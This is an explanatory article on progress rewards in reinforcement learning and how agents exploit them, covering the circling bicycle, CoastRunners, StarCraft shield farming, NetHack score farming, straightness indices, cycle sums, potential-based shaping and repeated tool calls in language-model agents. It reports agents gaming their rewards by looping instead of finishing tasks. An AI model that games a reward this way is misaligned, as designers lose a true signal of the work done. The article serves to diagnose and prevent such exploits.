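# Trajectory Geometry as a Reward for Progress, and How It Fails

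## Why an agent rewarded for progress may go in circles

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many tasks give a reward only on completion, so designers often add a progress reward, which the agent receives during the task for appearing to get closer to completing it. Some progress rewards unintentionally teach the agent to repeat a cycle of movements that earns the reward each time, and it never finishes the task.

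In an early case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent was trained to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal and not punished for driving away. It rode in circles around the starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* quote Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation that "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent collected reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and moved away on the other half without penalty.

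A rider circling the start at a radius of 20 metres gets 40 metres closer to the goal on each lap and then moves 40 metres back. At a radius of 50 metres, the distance each way is 100 metres. If the reward were one point per metre of approach, which is simpler than in the real experiment, 25 small laps or 10 large ones would earn as much as the whole ride to the goal. Either way, the rider would cover about 3.1 kilometres and could keep circling for more reward.

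### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) lists the state the agent received in the balancing stage: the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. An action is something the agent can do in a state. Here the agent chose a turning force on the handlebars and could also lean, which shifted the centre of mass to one side. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

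After each action the agent moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number and may be negative. In the balancing stage the only signal was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and at γ = 1 a late reward counts as much as an early one. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that is 500 steps away adds about 0.7 to the return, while a reward of 1 on every second step, forever, adds about 50. So discounting does not stop a loop from being attractive, and it can make the loop more attractive when the goal is far away.

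An optimal policy achieves the highest expected return from every state. The return is "expected" because the same action may have different results on different occasions. Researchers usually combine the states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor in one model, a Markov decision process. The name refers to the assumption that, as Laud (2004) puts it in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the best decision at any time depends only on the current state.

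A policy is optimal only relative to a reward function. If the designer changes the rewards, a different policy may become optimal, even one that is useless for the original task. The circling agent had found behaviour that its rewards favoured, so in this sense it was not a slow learner.

### Why designers add progress rewards

The practice is called shaping, a term from experimental psychology. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recall in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* how the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained a rat to push a lever. Waiting for the rat to push it by accident could take too long, so Skinner rewarded any movement toward the lever. A learning program has the same difficulty when its only reward comes at the end.

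Learning to balance the bicycle was slow. In one run that Randløv illustrates, the longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. Across 40 agents, it took an average of about 500 falls to learn to balance, which Randløv attributes partly to sparse feedback. A beginner at least falls often, so it is punished often, but an agent that falls within 7 metres would almost never receive a reward for reaching a goal a kilometre away.

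Even when a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which of its actions earned it. Randløv gives the example of an agent that turns the handlebars one way, then the other, then back, and then falls. The agent has to work out which turn caused the fall. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem. Laud uses the term "reward horizon" for the delay between taking an action and being able to estimate its value accurately. A good shaping reward shortens that delay. Laud's experiments, in a grid world and with a simulated two-legged walker, supported the prediction that a shorter horizon leads to faster learning.

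With sparse rewards, as Randløv points out, the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid, without knowing the right action in any situation. Adding a progress reward gives up some of this advantage, because the designer must also decide what counts as progress and may decide badly. Laud illustrates shaping with an animal that is rewarded for approaching a lever and penalized for doing nothing or moving away. The first bicycle experiments had no such penalty.

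The motive is the same in training language models. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one question and scores each against the group's average. Zhang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *StaRPO*, point out that if every answer in the group is wrong, the comparison gives the model nothing useful to learn from. A reward for the reasoning behind each answer can still separate better attempts from worse ones. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), a paper on language models that use external tools, reports that removing such a reward made validation scores fluctuate widely and improve more slowly. This evidence comes from a single system, and its reward judged the quality of tool use rather than geometry.

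A progress reward is not always necessary. About twenty years after the original bicycle experiments, researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent to balance and steer to a target without any shaping. More recently, *CycleRL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network in a detailed physics simulator to control a real bicycle. But success remains rare in some tasks even with better algorithms, and designers still reward progress in those tasks.

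### What a looping exploit is

A looping exploit is behaviour that collects reward by repeating a cycle of states without advancing the task. In a small example from Klassen's slides, four states lie in a row with the goal beyond the last. Every ordinary move scores −1, reaching the goal scores 100, and there is no discounting. To speed the agent up, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A step forward now scores 2 and a step back scores −1, so going forward and back gains the agent 1 point and returns it to where it began. An agent that does this 1,000 times before finishing scores 1,000 points more than one that goes straight to the goal, and each further repetition adds another point.

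Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the effect on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The agent started in the top left corner, and the only reward in the original task was in the bottom right corner, about 40 moves away. The researchers then added 1 point for every move right or down, the two directions that lead toward the goal. Each attempt ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs of 100 attempts, the agent that received this bonus directly got worse with practice, because it found a cycle that kept earning the bonus and stopped heading for the goal. Someone monitoring training could therefore see the total reward rise while performance on the task falls.

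Repetition alone doesn't show that an agent is exploiting its reward. The same researchers also used the cart-pole task, in which the agent moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole balanced on it for as long as possible. A bonus for moving the cart towards the side where the pole leans did much less damage there, because repeating that cycle keeps the pole up, which is the task. The bonus still distorted the objective a little, since an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would be doing the task ideally but would earn no bonus.

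### Net displacement, path length and straightness

An agent moving through space in a loop travels a long way but ends up near where it started. Three quantities capture this pattern in a recording of the agent's position at a series of moments.

- Net displacement (D) is the straight-line distance between the first and last points of the path.
- Path length (L) is the sum of the distances between successive recorded points.
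- The straightness index (S) is D divided by L.

A straight line is the shortest path between two points, so D cannot exceed L, and S runs from 0 for a closed loop to 1 for a straight path. If the agent never moves, L is zero and the ratio is undefined. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding a very small constant to L.

Three walks of 100 metres each show how the index behaves:

| Walk | D | L | S |
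|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m in a straight line | 100 m | 100 m | 1 |
| 50 m east, then 50 m north | 70.7 m | 100 m | 0.71 |
| Once round a circle 100 m in circumference | 0 m | 100 m | 0 |

In the L-shaped walk, D is the longest side of a right-angled triangle, √(50² + 50²) = 70.7 metres. S is a ratio of two lengths, so any L with equal arms scores 0.71, whatever its size. S is the same whether the walker wandered off course or took the shortest way round a building.

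The score also depends on the window, which is the stretch of path used to compute it. A full lap by the bicycle scores 0. Half a lap at a radius of 20 metres has a net displacement of 40 metres and a path length of 63 metres, so it scores 0.64, not far below the score for the L-shaped walk.

Zhang and colleagues call this ratio path efficiency and apply it to an embedding trajectory, the sequence of vectors that represent successive steps of a language model's text or reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) calls it directness and uses it to analyse reasoning models. The arithmetic is the same in a space of thousands of dimensions, but it doesn't establish whether "straight" reasoning is good reasoning.

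### Two ways to stop the loop

One remedy is to compute S over a window and reward the agent more when its path is straighter, or penalize it when the path closes on itself. *Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist's log of a robot project, describes a similar fix. After the robot learned to drive in tight circles, the hobbyist added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight.

The other remedy rewards only differences in a potential (Φ), a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. The added reward is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), so the agent loses when it retreats what it gained when it approached. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this addition leaves the optimal policies of the original task unchanged.

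In Klassen's row of states, assigning potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 turns the one-sided bonus into a reward of this kind. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. The round trip therefore loses 2 points, the same as it did without a bonus.

A potential requires an estimate of how good each state is, which usually means knowing something about where the goal is. The straightness index is easier to apply because it requires only a record of positions, but for the same reason it gives a perfectly straight ride away from the goal a score of 1. Some designers add a term that depends on reaching the goal. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) describes a navigation agent whose reward includes Success weighted by Path Length, a standard score that compares the distance travelled with the shortest route and gives nothing for a failed attempt, so a straight path to the wrong place earns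 nothing from that part of the reward.

### What animal tracks have to do with it

For decades, ecologists have described how animals move by dividing net displacement by path length. *Human disturbance, preys and refuge cover shape top predator movements* computes this index for wolves from satellite positions two hours apart, with one value for each 24-hour track. *Physical crowding truncates intrinsic Lévy-like motility into caste-specific movement regimes*, a study of termites in a circular arena, uses a five-second window, partly to limit the effect of the walls on the result. *Amino acids integrate behaviors in nerveless placozoans* considers several measures of tortuosity, or how much a path winds, for a small marine animal without a nervous system, and finds that this index, the simplest of them, best captured the observed changes.

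Reward designers can learn from ecologists, who have had to ask when the index can be trusted. Unlike an animal, an agent in training changes its route to improve its index, so a weakness in the index that would mislead a biologist can let the agent earn reward without doing the task.

Some of the weaknesses depend on the kind of movement. *Automated tracking and analysis of ant trajectories shows variation in forager exploration* uses the index because ants on a trail are expected to follow a directed path, towards a goal or in a fixed direction, rather than an exploratory search path. The *track metrics* guide to radiatR, a software package for analysing tracks, describes net displacement as unreliable for convoluted or random-search paths that end near where they began. An animal that has searched a wide area thoroughly and returned home can score as low as one that has only gone round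 in a circle.

Recording errors can also make trajectory measures unreliable. Bradshaw et al. (2007) added position errors to simulated tracks and found that errors large relative to the scale of movement can substantially bias how a track is interpreted. Using fewer of the recorded positions reduced the influence of the errors, but how much of the real movement pattern survived depended on the size of the error and the spatial scale.

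## Finding the cause of a loop

Loops have different causes, so a fix that stops one may not stop another. An agent may circle because each lap earns reward, either from a reward the designer added or from the task's own reward, or because the agent makes poor use of its record of what it has already done. Adding up the rewards along the loop usually shows the cause.

### The cycle sum

The cycle sum is the total reward an agent collects in one pass around a closed loop of states. A designer can compute it by finding a state that occurs twice in the record of a run and adding up the rewards between the two visits. It helps to total the task reward, which defines the job, separately from any reward the designer added to speed up learning.

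In Klassen's row of four states, every ordinary move costs 1 point and the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. One step forward and one step back give these totals:

| Move | Task reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Round trip | −2 | +3 | +1 |

With the task reward alone, an agent loses 2 points on each round trip, but with the bonus it gains 1. Without discounting, repeating the round trip forever earns an unlimited total, which is more than any policy that goes to the goal can earn.

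With discounting, a positive cycle sum no longer guarantees that looping gives the highest return. At γ = 0.99, an agent that starts in the first state and steps forward and back forever has a return of (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²), or about 51 points. Going straight to the goal returns 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³, or about 103, so the best policy is not to loop. At γ = 0.999, the loop returns about 501 points and the direct route about 106. A designer who finds a positive sum therefore still has to compare the return from looping with the return from going on to the goal. Looping is more likely to have the higher return when the goal is far away or its reward is small.

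Even if the rewards around a loop sum to zero or less, they may still be part of the cause. Suppose that circling earns 0 points, a crash loses 10 points, and the agent has never reached the goal. It may circle because everything else it has tried scored worse.

### When an added reward pays for the cycle

A loop need not be a path through space, as it is in the standard example of the circling bicycle. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes agents that controlled an army in the war game StarCraft II. The researchers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some of these units had shields that regenerated. The agents let those shields recover and then damaged them again, instead of destroying the units.

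The units could do this while barely moving, so the shape of their paths might reveal nothing. The cycle sum would reveal the problem, because the agents earned points for each recovery and attack while the enemy army stayed the same size.

In such cases the task reward is sound, and the designer can repair or remove the added reward. One repair is to limit how often the agent can receive it. *ELLA* (2021) presents a method that gives an agent a bonus for completing simple instructions that may help with a harder task. The method caps the bonus for each instruction in each episode to prevent cycles. When the agent completes the harder task, the method also subtracts the bonuses the agent has collected, so a successful run has the same return as it would have had without them.

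With a similar limit in Klassen's row, the agent would get the bonus only the first time it makes each forward step. It would still gain 1 point on the first round trip, but would lose 2 on every later one. Another repair is to turn the bonus into a difference in potential.

### When the task reward pays for the cycle

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent on the game score, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could move in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

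On this account, the score was the only reward, so there was no added bonus to remove, and its sum over each loop was positive. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves the best policies of the original task, and circling in the lagoon scored more than finishing the course.

Google DeepMind (2020) describes the same case as a shaping failure, with the targets as an extra reward on top of the goal of finishing quickly. The repair depends on whether finishing has a reward of its own. If it does, the designer can drop the points for targets or convert them into a potential. If the score is the only reward, the designer must first write a reward for finishing.

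Rewarding the intended goal directly may not be enough. In the dungeon game NetHack, a program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that a reward for winning alone gives an agent almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly use the game score as the reward. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly instead of moving on towards the end of the game. Replacing the score with a reward for winning would bring back the sparse feedback that the score was meant to fix.

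The layout of the environment matters too. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the course had no lagoon. If hit targets stayed down, a second lap of the lagoon would earn nothing. Computing cycle sums from recorded runs is therefore safer than judging a reward function by reading it.

OpenAI suggested training the agent to imitate human players, or having people evaluate some of its runs. Penalizing a winding path would be a poor substitute, because a boat that completes a proper lap of a closed circuit also ends where it began, which gives it a straightness index of 0.

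### When no reward pays for the cycle

Language model agents also repeat themselves on long tasks. An agent calls tools, which are functions that search, read files or change something, and reads the result of each call, known as the observation. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when its history grows too long, the surrounding software compresses it, usually by replacing the older steps with a summary.

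Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, studied what happens to repetition when software does this. They define a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier call with identical arguments and gets back an identical observation. If aₜ is the call at step t, oₜ the observation and κ a function that removes differences of formatting, each step has the signature

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

and step t is a repeat if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one repeat. This is a strict test of what repeats and a lenient test of how often, since a single wasted call is enough to count a whole run.

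In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. The repeated searches earned no reward. The agent later marked the server, which broke the loop.

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about 8 billion parameters, on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into exercises in tool use. With its full history available, the model looped in 29.0% of runs. When the software compressed the history into a summary at 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the rate rose to 57.3%, and at 2,048 tokens to 64.7%. Larger models also loop. On the 139 tasks long enough to trigger compression for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model looped in 33.1% of runs without compression and 61.9% with it.

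Runs with loops failed more often. Under compression, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of looping runs and 68% of the others. This does not show that loops caused the failures, since hard tasks take longer and give the agent more chances to repeat itself.

A separate test gives better evidence about the cause of the repeats. Chen and colleagues took 300 compressed histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before the model chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the record of the latest completed call and its observation, and one without that record. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the missing record caused the increase.

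But a missing record explains only some of the loops, because the model often had the information it needed and did not use it. The model looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its entire history, and under compression it repeated a call that was still in its context word for word in 25.2% of runs. Loop rates were still between 52.0% and 62.7% with three kinds of summary that explicitly recorded past actions.

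Repetition can also come from the software around a model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for places in agent programs where model calls, tool calls or handoffs between agents could repeat without an effective limit. They ran their tool on 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. A new reward would not fix these programs, which need a working stopping condition.

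### Which remedies stopped the repeats

Chen and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen3-8B with compressed histories:

| Remedy | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Reminder when the agent is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 |
| Episode-level penalty | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.53 |
| Duplicate blocker | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| Per-step penalty | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.39 |
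| Preference training (DeLoop) | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |

The duplicate blocker refuses to run a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. Its loop rate of 46.7% counts refused attempts, and only 5.7% of runs executed a repeat. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already run, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The blocker prevents repeated side effects, such as sending the same message twice, but saves little computation because the model still writes out every call.

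Both penalties used the same information, but the episode-level penalty gave one reward for a whole run, which didn't identify the actions that had lowered the score. The per-step penalty penalized each repeated call directly and reduced the loop rate far more. A straightness score for a whole path has the same drawback as the episode-level penalty because it doesn't identify where the path went wrong.

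DeLoop trains the model on pairs of actions from the model's own runs. It pairs each repeated call with the first later action in the same run that is a different call and is not itself a repeat. It then trains the model to prefer that later action in the situation where the model had repeated itself. The method needs no correct answers or task rewards, and 82.6% of its 8,000 training pairs came from runs that failed.

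The training method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

x is the history before the repeat, y⁻ is the repeated call, and y⁺ is the later alternative. π₀ is the original policy and π is the policy in training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant whose smaller values let π move further from π₀. The quantity falls when training raises the probability of the alternative by a larger factor than that of the repeat.

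Both the repeated call and the alternative in each pair matter. Training the model only to imitate the alternatives left the loop rate at 37.7%. When the researchers kept the repeated calls but replaced each alternative with a random action from the same history, the loop rate was 41.9%.

On the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the share of tasks solved rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Most of that model's failures evidently had other causes, and removing the loops mainly saved time and computation. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 37.7% to 44.8%. Compression had lowered its share by 9.0 percentage points, and the training recovered 7.1 of them.

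The benefit also varied between environments. Chen and colleagues trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter model on additional kinds of task and tested it on AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated apps. Its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

A low loop rate can be a bad sign, because an agent that stops almost at once has little opportunity to repeat itself. With a higher learning rate, the same training reduced the loop rate to 0.7%, but the model took only 1.60 steps per task and solved 19.3%. The standard version seems to have avoided stopping too early. On the 164 tasks that it answered within four steps on average, it took 2.7 steps and solved 30.1% of runs. The untrained model solved the same percentage on those tasks but took 13.0 steps.

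Reminders worked better in another system. *RADAgent* (2026), which uses open models to run genetic-sequencing software, reports that a reminder stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases. The model tended to keep repeating a tool call because it did not detect that the task was complete, and the reminder made it write a summary instead. Getting a model to stop after finishing a task is easier than getting it to find the right next step in an unfinished one. The measures also differ, because Chen and colleagues' loop rate counts a run that has looped even if a reminder then ends the loop. But their reminder hardly changed the number of steps either, so it probably did little to end the loops.

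### Detecting repeats without geometry

When states or actions are discrete and the program records them exactly, a designer can look for repeats directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends computing a hash, a short code that is the same for identical inputs, from each tool call and its arguments. The program reports a loop if the same hash appears twice within a set number of steps. The guide also suggests limiting the total number of steps and checking whether the agent's state has changed recently.

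Comparing only calls can give false alarms, because an agent may have good reason to recheck something after changing it. In Chen and colleagues' compressed runs, 24.9% of steps repeated a call and got the same observation, while 10.6% repeated a call and got a new one. A detector that compared only calls would have wrongly flagged roughly three in ten repeats.

Some researchers build a penalty for repetition into the reward. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (2025), an online copy of a 2001 conference paper, describes agents that learn to send data packets through a network and lose 100 points for each cycle they create. The penalty doesn't change the optimal policy, because returning to a node only adds travel time, so a shortest path never contains a cycle. Each packet stored only the last two nodes it had visited, so the method could detect only short cycles.

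*Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (Wagner, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to exploration by giving an agent a penalty of 1 point whenever it repeated a state and action within an episode. The agent was tested in MiniGrid and MiniHack, two sets of grid-based puzzles where rewards can be very rare. The program hashed the agent's view at several sizes, from a square of 9 by 9 cells down to a strip of 2 by 1. The small views let the agent learn that turning left four times, which leaves it facing the same way, is pointless wherever it stands. But different places look alike in the small views, so these produce more apparent cycles than the large ones. Wagner and colleagues therefore combined the views and gave more weight to those the agent had seen less often. Their agent needed less experience than competing methods in a range of the puzzles.

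Such a penalty stops a looping exploit only if it exceeds the reward from the loop. In Klassen's row, the second round trip repeats two pairs of state and action, so a penalty of 1 for each changes the cycle sum from +1 to −1. If the forward bonus were 5 points instead of 3, the sum would be +3 before the penalty and +1 after it, so the agent would still gain by looping. The penalty can also discourage progress when the program's description of a state is incomplete. An agent that fetches a key and returns to a locked door has made progress, but a program that records only the agent's position would count the return as a repeat.

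Exact matching fails when states vary continuously. A bicycle almost never returns to the same position, speed and angle of lean, so a test for identical states could miss hours of circling. Rounding the measurements makes matches possible, but rounding too coarsely treats different situations as the same, and rounding too finely still misses the loop.

Paraphrase causes the same difficulty in text, because a language model can restate a step in new words and the two versions will have different hashes. A looser test, however, may count useful work as repetition. Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicate calls, which use the same tool with different arguments, where either the observation is the same or the arguments differ only slightly. With the full history, these calls appeared in 75.7% of tasks and were more common in tasks the model solved. When they treated nearly identical observations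 as the same in choosing training pairs, the loop rate fell to 3.0%, but the model solved only 20.0% of tasks.

Geometry helps here because it measures how close two states are, even when they aren't identical. A designer can approximate the cycle sum by adding up the rewards between two moments when the bicycle is in nearly the same place. Finding the cause still requires the rewards, since a lap that earns 40 points can have exactly the same shape as one that earns nothing.

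## Rewarding progress as a difference in potential

Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in potential to the task reward. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, a policy is optimal with F if and only if it is optimal without it. This property, called policy invariance, holds even if the potential is a poor estimate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) makes this point about potentials built with the help of models that interpret images and text, which can be wrong.

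### Why the optimal policies stay the same

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The terms with Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is called a telescoping sum. If the agent continues forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot affect this amount because it is already in s₀ when it makes its first choice. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best.

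The result also holds for single actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. Klassen points out that this holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is just as close to optimal without it.

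Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values include Φ(s) makes the same updates from the same experience as a learner that receives F as a reward. If both choose actions by comparing the Q-values within each state, as most methods do, they also choose each action with the same probability.

A good potential therefore estimates the best achievable return from each state. If Φ(s) equalled that return exactly, every state would have an optimal value of zero in the shaped task, and learning would be easy. Ng, Harada and Russell approximated this return in a grid where each step had a reward of −1 and a move succeeded with probability 0.8, and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated 0.8 squares of progress per step and set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

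A bad guess can slow learning even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. Wiewiora notes that if the initial Q-values are too low, an agent may take time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal. Starting with values that are too high avoids this in deterministic environments.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and cannot be written as a difference in potential, then there is some task, with its own transition probabilities and rewards, in which adding it makes a suboptimal policy look best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the potential-difference form is necessary only if the designer assumes nothing about the task, and only up to a positive rescaling of the rewards.

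So a bonus of another form may be harmless in a particular task. In Klassen's row of states, the direct route remained the best policy under the one-sided bonus of 3 points at γ = 0.99, but looping became better at γ = 0.999. The penalty for sending data packets in cycles was safe because a shortest path never contains a cycle. In both cases safety depends on the task, so the designer has to check it again if the task changes.

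Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact test for a single task. Optimizing a process reward, which scores intermediate steps, is guaranteed to preserve the best outcome only if, after every possible history, every action that is best under the process reward is also best for the final outcome. Applying the test requires knowing the best actions, and a designer who knew them would have little need for shaping. A difference in potential passes the test even when the designer doesn't know the best actions.

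### Repairing the forward-and-back example

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four states in Klassen's row, and no discounting, a move between the first two earns these rewards:

| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | 3 − 0 = +3 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −4 |
| Round trip | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The shaping rewards cancel in the same way on any loop, because a loop ends in the state where it began. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding one lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius would then earn 40 points on the way towards the goal and lose 40 on the way back.

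With discounting, the shaping rewards around a cycle do not always sum to zero, but the agent still gains no advantage from shaping by repeating the cycle. Suppose the bicycle stands still 1,000 metres from the goal, with a potential of −1,000 and γ = 0.99. It receives −990 + 1,000 = +10 points on each step, for a discounted total of 1,000 points if it stands there forever. A ride to the goal, where the potential is 0, earns the same 1,000 points of shaping reward plus the task's reward for arriving. When Wiewiora writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from shaping, the benefit must be understood as relative to what the agent would receive for doing something else.

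### Loops that shaping cannot remove

Policy invariance also preserves bad policies, so if looping is optimal for the task reward, it is still optimal after shaping. Suppose the 3 points for each forward move in Klassen's row were part of the task reward, like points in a game. The round trip would then earn 1 point from the task, and any potential would add 0, leaving the cycle sum at +1.

The same applies to the boat in CoastRunners. A potential that rose along the course might have drawn the boat towards the finish early in training, but the agent would have had more reason to turn back as it learned more about the score.

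Shaping of this form therefore does not introduce loops, and a designer can safely use it to replace a bonus that has caused one. If the task reward itself makes looping optimal, removing the loop requires a different task reward or an added reward that deliberately changes the optimal policy.

### Leaving out the discount

The guarantee depends on details that are easy to get wrong in code. One is the discount in front of Φ(s′). The plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) seems a natural measure of progress, but it contains an extra term:

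Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The extra term rewards the agent on every step for being in a state with a high potential. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.9, this bonus is 0.009 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 0.9 if the agent stays there forever.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, examined this error in robots that handle objects. They trained a model on about 3,400 hours of video to estimate a robot's progress from several camera views, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at completion, and used the estimate as a potential. With the plain difference as the reward, they showed, the return over T steps is

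−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_{T−1})] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T)

They then let T grow without limit, so the last term disappears. An agent maximizes what is left by spending as much time as possible in states with high potentials. Tan and colleagues conclude that the agent will reach a good state quickly and stay there instead of completing the task. They call this the "semantic trap".

The conclusion does not follow if finishing earns credit. When an attempt ends at completion, T is finite, and the last term is the credit for finishing. When the attempt continues after completion, the finished state has the highest potential, so the agent does best by finishing and staying there. A robot that stands still at a progress of 0.9 earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 on each step, while a move that is certain to complete the task earns 0.1, even without a separate reward for success.

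The trap does exist when the last step is risky. Suppose the robot at 0.9 can wait or try to insert a part. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 and earns a task reward of 1. Otherwise the robot drops the part and its progress falls to 0 for good. With γ = 0.99, the expected returns are:

| Reward | Waiting forever | Trying | Advantage of trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
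| With Φ(s′) − Φ(s) added | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) added | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The second row gives completion a potential of 1, and the third sets the potential to 0 once the task ends. With the plain difference, the robot would try only if its chance of success were above 45%. The correct form subtracts 0.009 for each step of waiting, which eventually cancels the 0.9 the robot received for getting that far, so trying has the same advantage as in the original task.

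Tan and colleagues' experiments fit this account. On three real-world tasks, robots trained with the full method succeeded in 85.0% of attempts, compared with 41.3% without the policy-invariant shaping. Robots trained without the shaping stalled in "good enough" states. The wider set of tasks included inserting and assembling parts, where a failed attempt can undo earlier progress, so the risk of losing progress is a plausible reason for the stalling.

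The comparison with a sparse reward, given only for completing the task, also fits the theorem. Over ten simulated tasks, shaping changed the speed of learning much more than the result. The success rate was 81.0% with the shaped reward and 79.9% with the sparse one, but training reached 80% of its final rate in 395 attempts with shaping and 560 without. On eight real tasks, the success rates were 95.2% with shaping and 68.0% without, though the two groups of robots also used different learning algorithms.

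Policy invariance is useful only to the extent that the task reward is correct. To let robots train without human supervision, Tan and colleagues gave the task reward whenever the estimated progress reached 0.95, so the same model determined both the potential and the task reward. In a test on 180 recorded attempts, the model classified 92.8% of the outcomes correctly. If a robot finds an unfinished position that the model scores at 0.95 or higher, correct shaping will not steer the robot away from it.

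### A potential left over at the end

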